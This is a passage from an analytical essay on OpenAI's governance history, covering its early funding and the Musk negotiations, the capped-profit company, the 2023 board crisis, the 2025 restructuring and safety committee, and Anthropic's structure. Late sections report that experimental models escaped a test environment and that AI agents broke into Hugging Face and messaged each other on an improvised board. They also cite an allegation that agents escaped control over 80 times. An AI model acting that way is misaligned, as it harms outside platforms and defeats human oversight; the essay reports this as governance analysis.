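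Roughly 13% of the announced $1 billion arrived. If Musk had covered everything that others did not, he would have owed about $910 million, and he gave around 4% of that. But the founders never budgeted for a billion. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year, and other donors $5 million a year. At $35 million a year, raising the billion would have taken more than 28 years. The nonprofit's 2017 tax return, among the exhibits listed by The Verge, shows revenue of about $33 million, so donations were close to this plan. But the plan was small next to DeepMind's spending in 2016, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, estimated at about $250 million before counting compute.

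A small lab could still refuse a supplier's conditions. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if the lab would try out and promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Four days later Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time.

### A forecast, more than a shortage

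In June 2017 the researcher Ilya Sutskever, another founder, explained to Musk why the old budget would not last. Labs had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. The next month he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run it over the following year, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI.

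The bill for the coming year was therefore at most $18 million, about half of what the nonprofit took in during 2017. The founders were reacting to what they expected to need later, which depended heavily on the growth rate they assumed. If annual hardware spending started at $12 million, it would pass $10 billion after ten years if it doubled each year, or after three if it grew tenfold each year. OpenAI later said that everyone understood in 2017 that the lab needed billions of dollars a year. But in the published emails, the first explicit demand for billions a year is from Musk in December 2018.

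The founders had other motives too. In December 2016, Musk told associates that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. The July 2017 discussion of a new structure grew out of a possible merger with the chip maker Cerebras. That September, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers had every reason to pick out that line, but the founders did stand to gain personally from a change they could also justify by the cost of compute.

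### Who would be in charge

By July 2017, according to a message from Brockman, he, Musk and Sutskever all thought that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form. In August an OpenAI program beat the best human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. A donor who supplies much of the budget can apply the same pressure as an investor, and Musk withheld his quarterly $5 million donation during the talks. Reid Hoffman covered the gap.

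The founders agreed on a for-profit company much more easily than on who would run it. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a share split that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11.01% each. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed to appoint four directors against the other founders' three, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected his influence to fall to a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. But his plan required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment, and his four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked.

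Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (PBC) to become the new OpenAI, eight years before OpenAI adopted that form.

On 20 September, a day after considering their final commitment, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They offered to give up shares and to make themselves "easily firable", but objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that their power to leave would restrain him, but they answered that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual who might leave. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

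Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would pay nothing more until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The nonprofit survived because it was each side's second choice. Musk wanted a company he controlled, Brockman and Sutskever came to want one without him, and each side preferred keeping the nonprofit to giving in to the other. No rule in the charter decided the matter. September 2017 was therefore a near miss. Suppose the chance that the nonprofit would still appoint OpenAI's directors in October 2025 fell to 0.2 during those forty days and recovered to 0.6 when the talks broke down. Capoccia and Kelemen's formula then gives a score of about 1.1, as high as the more generous estimate for DeepMind's sale. If the chance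 never fell below 0.5, the score is about 0.3. The founders' own description of how close they came to committing favours the 0.2 figure.

Brockman still wanted a for-profit after the deadlock. On 6 November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation. He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and foresaw a nasty fight. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, asked the nonprofit-law professor Sam Brunson whether this amounted to fraud. Brunson doubted it, unless the founders had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary, because a charity may own a profitable business. The founders could therefore create a for-profit without converting the charity itself.

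### Tesla, digital tokens and Musk's exit

The founders then looked for money that would leave the nonprofit intact. Altman thought they could certainly raise tens of millions of dollars in donations, and Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible. Holden Karnofsky was a leader of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. He had disliked the for-profit plan and might have given more to a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

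OpenAI also considered an initial coin offering, the sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. Members of its safety team objected in January 2018, and Musk refused to support the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. Brockman reported that potential backers had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite for investments".

In an email of 31 January, Karpathy suggested that OpenAI merge with Tesla and use it "as its cash cow". He argued that OpenAI could not keep up with Google on its existing funding, that building a product would distract its researchers, and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. Musk agreed and said only Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of matching Google. According to OpenAI, Musk's offer would have meant an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. The offer was close to the one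 DeepMind's founders had accepted from Google in 2014, and OpenAI's founders had seen the results of that deal.

Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. He kept paying its rent until September 2020, but told an aide he meant to recruit three or four people from OpenAI for Tesla. In December 2018 he estimated that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google.

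### The capped-profit company

After Musk left, nobody on the board was blocking the company Brockman had wanted, but the founders kept the nonprofit in control. In March 2018 Altman was gauging four or five large corporations' interest in an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. In August he sent Musk draft terms advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, was unimpressed and called the proposal a "pretty plain vanilla" for-profit structure.

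OpenAI announced its new structure on 11 March 2019 in a post called *OpenAI LP*. The new company was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as general partner, and investors and employees shared in the returns as limited partners. According to OpenAI (2019), all investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the mission first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

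OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money. It later testified that the caps totaled more than $250 billion, which investors and employees had to receive before the nonprofit got a share of what remained. If the company had paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received at most $50 billion, or a sixth. OpenAI's post said the goal was for most of the value to benefit everyone, but the company would have had to pay out more than $500 billion before most of the money went to the nonprofit.

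Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI still had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. The draft announcement he sent Musk the following March included the admission that OpenAI had not managed to raise billions as a nonprofit. OpenAI left this out of the published version and wrote instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

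### Microsoft's first billion

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for up to $20 billion of profit, according to the order on FindLaw. That is 20 times its investment, not the 100 times that Ebrahim gives. OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples in later rounds, and the multiple fell again, to six, when Microsoft invested $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion.

Microsoft's money came with terms that OpenAI would not have accepted in 2016. Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019) and its preferred partner for turning its technology into products (Microsoft, 2019). Some of the billion might go straight back to Microsoft as payment for computing (Fortune, 2019). Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. However, the contract gave Microsoft an exclusive licence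 to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it as open source. Microsoft's commercial rights did not cover AGI.

In March 2018, when Altman first described his commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talented people so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

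The 2019 reorganisation is a clear case of what Thelen calls layering, in which a new arrangement is added on top of an old one. The nonprofit kept its board, its charitable purpose and its right to run the company. But OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the partnership, as its own witness later testified. The nonprofit's remaining work was to govern the company, run educational programmes and host policy work. Its directors kept their formal authority, but their staff now had a financial stake in the company's success and their main supplier was also an investor.

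### Capital or the choice of 2015?

The need for capital explains well why OpenAI took on investors. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and others would not donate billions and wanted a return. OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge, so the founders would almost certainly have taken investment within a few years, whoever sat on the board.

DeepMind's history also supports the structural explanation. In 2018, while Altman was drafting his terms, DeepMind's leaders were negotiating with Google over a company that would serve a global interest and have long-term funding. They wanted something similar even though they had never run a charity. Perhaps any group that feared AGI and needed billions would have arrived at a hybrid. But the two cases aren't independent. Hoffman backed both DeepMind's attempt to leave Google and OpenAI's partnership, so the idea may have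 spread through the same few donors.

The cost of compute doesn't explain why the nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI's leaders had several other ways to raise money.

| Form | Who would have chosen the board | What stood in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nonprofit living on gifts | The sitting directors | Even the optimists expected hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions |
| A PBC under Musk | Musk, at least at first | Brockman and Sutskever would not give him control |
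| A part of Tesla | Tesla | The staff did not want to work there |
| A PBC without Musk | Founders and investors | Brockman expected a fight and thought it would be wrong |
| A new company outside OpenAI | Founders and investors | The nonprofit owned the technology, and Musk had demanded a promise to stay |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) without Musk was probably the most likely alternative, and Brockman's notes are strong evidence that the 2015 decision to start as a nonprofit prevented it. He wanted such a company and thought investors would fund it, but he held back because OpenAI was already a charity and a large donor could say its leaders had deceived him. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit. If the founders had followed Musk's suggestion to set up an ordinary company alongside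 a charity, Brockman would not have needed to convert a nonprofit into a company.

Leaving to start a new company, as Musk had suggested twice in 2017, would have ended the charity's involvement. In 2019 OpenAI had only about 100 employees, and a group of them could have raised money elsewhere on their reputation, as some colleagues did two years later to found Anthropic. But they would have had to leave behind the nonprofit's code, models and name, and Microsoft was already offering to pay for the supercomputer they wanted.

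## Did the nonprofit still bind OpenAI once billions were at stake?

Nobody seriously tested the nonprofit's authority over OpenAI's capped-profit company for more than four years after the company was created in 2019. Three tests followed within thirty months. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. From late 2024 OpenAI's leaders tried to separate the business from the nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California opposed them. In the spring of 2026 Musk asked a federal jury to find that OpenAI's move towards profit had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund.

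### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the other three that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

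The directors had full formal control. The nonprofit ran the company through an entity it wholly owned, the directors chose their own successors, and four votes were enough to fire Altman. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors owed their duty to the mission, so they did not have to keep the company going. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner argued during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission.

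The staff could still leave, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy their shares at a valuation of some $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation that spring, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

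Microsoft made the threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there and that their colleagues could join them. Microsoft already owned the computers that ran OpenAI's models and held a licence to the technology short of AGI. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had nearly the same people working on nearly the same models, while the nonprofit would have controlled a company with its name, some code and almost no employees.

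Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

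The directors used their most important power against the wishes of OpenAI's funders, and their decision was reversed within a week. The 2019 reorganisation largely explains why. It had moved every employee into the company and given them a share in its profits. According to WTOP, the nonprofit's own spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. When the crisis came, the directors still had legal authority over the organisation, but everyone who worked there had a financial reason to side with the chief executive.

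In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that their freedom to leave would not restrain him once the company was close to AGI. In 2023 the staff's freedom to leave was enough to defeat the board, because the directors could not replace them and a rich partner was ready to hire them all at once.

The crisis also interrupted the process by which the board chose its own members. The directors who left in 2023 had to negotiate their successors with Sam Altman, whom they had dismissed.

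Another explanation is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. They gave the staff almost no reasons, had no successor whom the staff would accept, and did not prepare Microsoft. A board that had published its evidence on the first day might have kept more people on its side. Toner and McCauley instead argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had an obvious interest in blaming the structure, just as their critics had in blaming them. Poor handling probably lost the board some support, but it is hard to believe that it explains the opposition of nine out of ten employees.

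The crisis did not change the nonprofit's legal position. The new directors had the same powers as the old ones, and public officials could still enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

### The plan to separate the business

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares, with no more power than any other minority shareholder, and hire its own staff to "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, cites reports that the nonprofit's shares would have been worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation and 9% at the valuation it was seeking from new investors.

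Nearly all of OpenAI's directors and shareholders wanted the change, and at an ordinary company they could have settled it among themselves. But OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice explained that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's were "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after hearing news of the plan, eleven weeks before OpenAI published it. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation and coordinated with her.

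Neither attorney general had to approve the deal. OpenAI only needed them not to sue, and each eventually agreed in writing not to object. They were still in a strong position, because a charity that gives up control of a business must receive a fair price and keep serving its purpose, and a court can block a deal that fails on either count. The 2024 funding would turn into debt without a conversion, so a long lawsuit would have been expensive even if OpenAI had won. Investors wrote that clause to put pressure on OpenAI, but it also strengthened the attorneys general, who could delay the deal by suing.

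In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, more than three times the reported value of its planned stake. OpenAI's board refused, saying the nonprofit was not for sale. Whatever Musk's motives, his offer provided a much higher figure for judging whether the charity was getting a fair deal.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office goes further, crediting "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Negotiations continued for almost six more months, until the deal closed on 28 October.

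| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit, which managed the company itself | Shareholders | The nonprofit alone |
| Who can remove them | The nonprofit | Shareholders | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes within limits |
| What counts in safety decisions | The mission before profit | The mission balanced against returns | Only the mission |
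| Who can halt a release on safety grounds | The nonprofit | The company | The nonprofit's safety committee |
| Limit on investors' returns | Caps | Not mentioned, then dropped | None |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | No special right |

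### What the nonprofit kept

The restructuring agreements contain about twenty commitments. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board through its Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create any other shares that can vote for directors. Without the vetoes on new shares, the company could leave the Foundation's shares in place but dilute their voting power until they no longer mattered.

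On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the one in the PBC statute, under which directors balance the two. OpenAI put the stricter duty in the company's certificate of incorporation, relying on a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate alter how a board exercises its authority.

The duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware's rules for PBCs, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the company balances interests, and most of them would gain nothing from stricter safety. The Foundation has the shares and a reason to sue, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board it would be suing. That leaves the attorneys general to enforce the duty. Bonta can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement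 without his consent.

The phrase "safety and security" is also open to interpretation. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. A September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the two entities set out the committee's detailed powers, but OpenAI has published neither. A company could keep every word of the commitment and still treat fewer and fewer decisions as questions of safety, which Thelen would call drift.

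### What it gave up

The Foundation no longer manages the business, but it chooses the people who do. Its share of the company's value fell to 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%, which was worth about $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used at the time. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also no longer exclude AGI. Under the old exclusion, the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market altogether.

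The loss of the profit caps is harder to value because it depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. If the caps totaled $250 billion and the Foundation was entitled to everything above them, its new 26% share of all payouts is worth the same as the old claim when the company has paid out about $338 billion. Below that, the Foundation is better off under the new terms. At $1 trillion it would get $260 billion, compared with up to $750 billion under the caps. The Foundation now gets less if AGI produces enormous wealth, which is the case the founders designed the caps for.

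The warrant may make up part of the difference. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when its safety committee should be careful.

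Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy lead groups in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they object that no independent appraiser confirmed that 26% was a fair exchange, and warn that a court could still order a larger stake. Their objection is too sweeping, since Moelis analysed the deal for Delaware, and Bonta relied on OpenAI's statement that the terms were financially fair when he agreed not to object. But the public has not seen a valuation, so outsiders cannot check whether 26% was fair.

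### What the reorganisation is evidence of

OpenAI's December 2024 plan shows what its leaders and investors would have done if nobody outside the company had been able to object. In most of the other cases such a comparison is guesswork, but here OpenAI wrote the plan down. The difference between the plan and the outcome is therefore a fair measure of what the 2015 decision was worth ten years later: the right to choose the board, a strict duty on safety and about $100 billion in shares, though part of that last figure reflects a higher valuation.

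Investors did get the caps on their returns removed, and OpenAI now has ordinary shares that it can sell on a stock exchange. This fits the narrower version of the structural explanation, in which the cost of compute makes it very hard to limit returns but does not determine who appoints the directors. Charity law was a reproduction mechanism that did not depend on the founders. It preserved the nonprofit's control even though, by 2024, Altman and Brockman wanted to end it.

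Capoccia and Kelemen's formula gives a less settled answer. Suppose the chance that the nonprofit would keep choosing the board fell to 0.2 when OpenAI published its plan and recovered to 0.9. If the juncture ended with the reversal in May 2025, its score is about 0.95 by early December 2026. If it lasted until the deal closed in October, its score is about 0.2, because the arrangement has existed for barely longer than the negotiations took. The earlier date seems better, since negotiators spent the later months mostly settling terms, but thirteen months is too short to show that the arrangement is durable.

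The attorneys general succeeded where the directors of 2023 had failed, mainly because the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft did not work on them. OpenAI could in theory have moved some of its operations, and Bonta took that possibility seriously, since elected officials look after jobs and tax revenue as well as the interests of humanity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which announced the deal, lists OpenAI's promise to remain in California beside the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety.

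### Musk's lawsuit and the clock

Musk's suit went further than the attorneys general's demands. Besides damages, he asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If he had won all of it, the court would have undone both the 2019 decision and the 2025 deal.

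On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, so they never decided whether anyone had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. The time limit for claims like Musk's generally starts when the claimant knew, or reasonably should have known, of the wrong. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, the court found that Musk had reached that point years before he sued in 2024.

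The founders' emails make that finding easy to understand. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. If the limit is three years, a suit filed in August 2024 reaches back only to August 2021. By then the capped-profit company was more than two years old, and Microsoft had long since invested its first billion dollars.

Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had taken the charity. But that date is hard to pin down when an organisation changes by layering. In 2019 OpenAI could describe the partnership as a modest addition that left the nonprofit in charge, and a donor who sued then would have struggled to show much harm. By the time any harm was clear, the earliest and most important steps were too old to challenge.

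Time limits on lawsuits are therefore an unusually strong reproduction mechanism. They need no supporters or upkeep, and they protect a step whether or not it was lawful. There are good reasons for them, since investors who arrived in 2023 could not have known what Musk and Altman had said to each other in 2015. But in this case they protected the commercial company created in 2019 and did nothing to preserve the nonprofit's control over it. The company and the nonprofit's control are both lasting effects of OpenAI's early history, and they now conflict.

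The jury's finding binds Musk but not the state. California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the office could in principle sue over the 2019 transfers until 2029. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 deal but reserved his other rights.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he won completely on the time limits, he would probably get only another trial, because no jury has yet weighed his main accusation. The longer that takes, the more shares OpenAI will have sold to people outside the dispute, and the less willing any judge is likely to be to break up the company.

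### Whether anyone uses the powers

The trial gave the public its best evidence about the safety committee. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had also held up other releases, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened.

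The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, as the attorneys general intended, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive. A delay of a few days costs OpenAI little, but blocking the release of a flagship model while Anthropic and Google sell theirs would cost it a great deal. Nobody has reported the committee blocking such a release, so its power has not yet been tested under pressure.

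In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from a test environment, and that hundreds of AI agents had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

The incident exposed a gap in the design. The committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but these models had not been released. Its mandate also covers development, but it can act on a problem in testing only if someone tells it. Not For Private Gain points out that agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard of this. OpenAI responded to the criticism by giving the committee oversight of the investigation, slowing some training, and promising new safeguards and an update to its safety rules. It restarted its largest training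 run on 28 August.

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the agreements, which give the nonprofit's committee the final say on safety. The Foundation cannot easily blame the company for a lack of staff, because the company must supply reasonable resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

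The Foundation could afford employees of its own. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. OpenAI has since said that the Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, as a start on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. Critics answer that $1 billion is less than 1% of what the Foundation owns, while the law would require a private foundation to pay out about 5%. It may be more telling that the Foundation has no visible budget for oversight when it plans to spend $1 billion on grants.

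### The same people on both boards

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards by requiring the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, one of the best-known specialists in AI safety, who once led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. His appointment filled the vacancy that Not For Private Gain had complained about.

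The *OpenAI Report Card*, which opponents of the restructuring published a year after the deal, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. On any vote where the interests of the charity and the company conflict, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to form a majority. Christiano's expertise still makes the appointment more than a formality, because the committee's work depends on directors who can understand a technical report and know what is missing from it.

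The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists business ties. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the chip maker whose possible merger with OpenAI prompted the 2017 for-profit talks. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

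In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed the twenty commitments. It judged five kept, eight presumably kept, one partly kept and one uncertain, and two had not yet fallen due. It classed the other three as possibly broken: the mission-only duty on safety, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independent majority. For most of the eight presumably kept, there is no public record to check. The first annual report on the company's progress towards its mission, due by the end of October 2026, was supposed to help with this. OpenAI had not published it when the review appeared, and the campaign asked for it to include the committee's record, budget and part in the July incident.

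Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. This did not release anyone from a duty, because a charity's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, not in a summary on a tax form. Delaware's announcement describes that purpose as including the safe development of AGI, and the agreements kept it unchanged. The *OpenAI Report Card* therefore overreaches when it treats the edit as the removal of safety from the mission, though the edit may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities.

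### California goes to court

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

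The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance statutes rather than charity law, so it could have brought the same claims if OpenAI had always been an ordinary company. The agreements had given Bonta's office regular meetings with the company's senior staff and a right to timely information, yet the office says it could not get a full list of incidents. Charity law was very effective when OpenAI needed officials' consent to a transaction, but it has been less useful for supervising a lab's week-to-week work. It would also have been harder to prove that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties than that the company had misled the public.

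### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman then ruled out 2026 in an interview, saying the company had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Nothing in the public record suggests that the Foundation's board made the decision, so the delay is not evidence that the nonprofit is restraining the company.

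A listing would not by itself affect the Class N shares. Their rights last as long as the Foundation holds them, and Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. They warn investors that the company's controller puts the mission before the share price, and they have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks in full. But the Foundation's continued power to appoint the board should reassure anyone who worries that market pressure will override the nonprofit.

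The Foundation's control is weakest over the removal of directors. Shareholders can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the holdings of October 2025, investors who wanted to do this against the Foundation's wishes would have needed Microsoft and about 84% of everyone else. That would be difficult, partly because the Foundation itself holds 26%, but it would become easier if the Foundation sold ordinary shares to pay for its grants or the company issued many new ones. Shareholders still could not choose the replacements, but they could make it uncomfortable for a director to hold up a product.

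The Foundation could also give up the Class N shares. Under the agreement with California, its own board makes that decision, and most of the board's members would by then be directors of a listed company with public shareholders. The board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction of the Class N rights. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, and anyone who wanted to stop the change would have to go to court within about three weeks.

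In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, whose shares had traded publicly for decades. Pennsylvania's attorney general, concerned mainly about the town of Hershey and its jobs, persuaded a judge to block the sale, and the trustees gave up. A charity's control of a listed company can therefore survive for a very long time if the official who receives the notice sees a reason to act.

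## Could Anthropic design its own lock-in?

Anthropic also has a trust that chooses most of its directors, but no public official supervises the trust. The arrangement goes back to early 2021, when the founders left OpenAI and started a company instead of a charity. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) lists seven founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had worked at or with OpenAI and had seen it attach an investor-funded company to its nonprofit in 2019. They tried to settle in advance who would control their own company once it needed far more money than they had.

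### Why a company and not a charity

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, who had led its research, was leaving. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common assumption that he and his colleagues had objected to Microsoft's investment. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, that the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He was running a competitor by then, and interviews given years later are weaker evidence than the emails that Musk's lawsuit made public.

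Anthropic's founders could have set up another nonprofit. In May 2021 they raised $124 million, about as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had received from all its donors, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk. But the founders believed that research on the safety of the most capable models required building such models, and they expected the costs to grow. A nonprofit would eventually have needed a subsidiary that could sell shares, as OpenAI's did. A public benefit corporation (PBC) could sell shares, and give them to staff, from the start.

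The choice also meant that no charity owned the technology, so no attorney general could later demand a fair price for it or block a reorganisation. In 2021 this probably looked like a way to avoid legal complications, but since OpenAI's reorganisation it has looked more like the loss of a safeguard.

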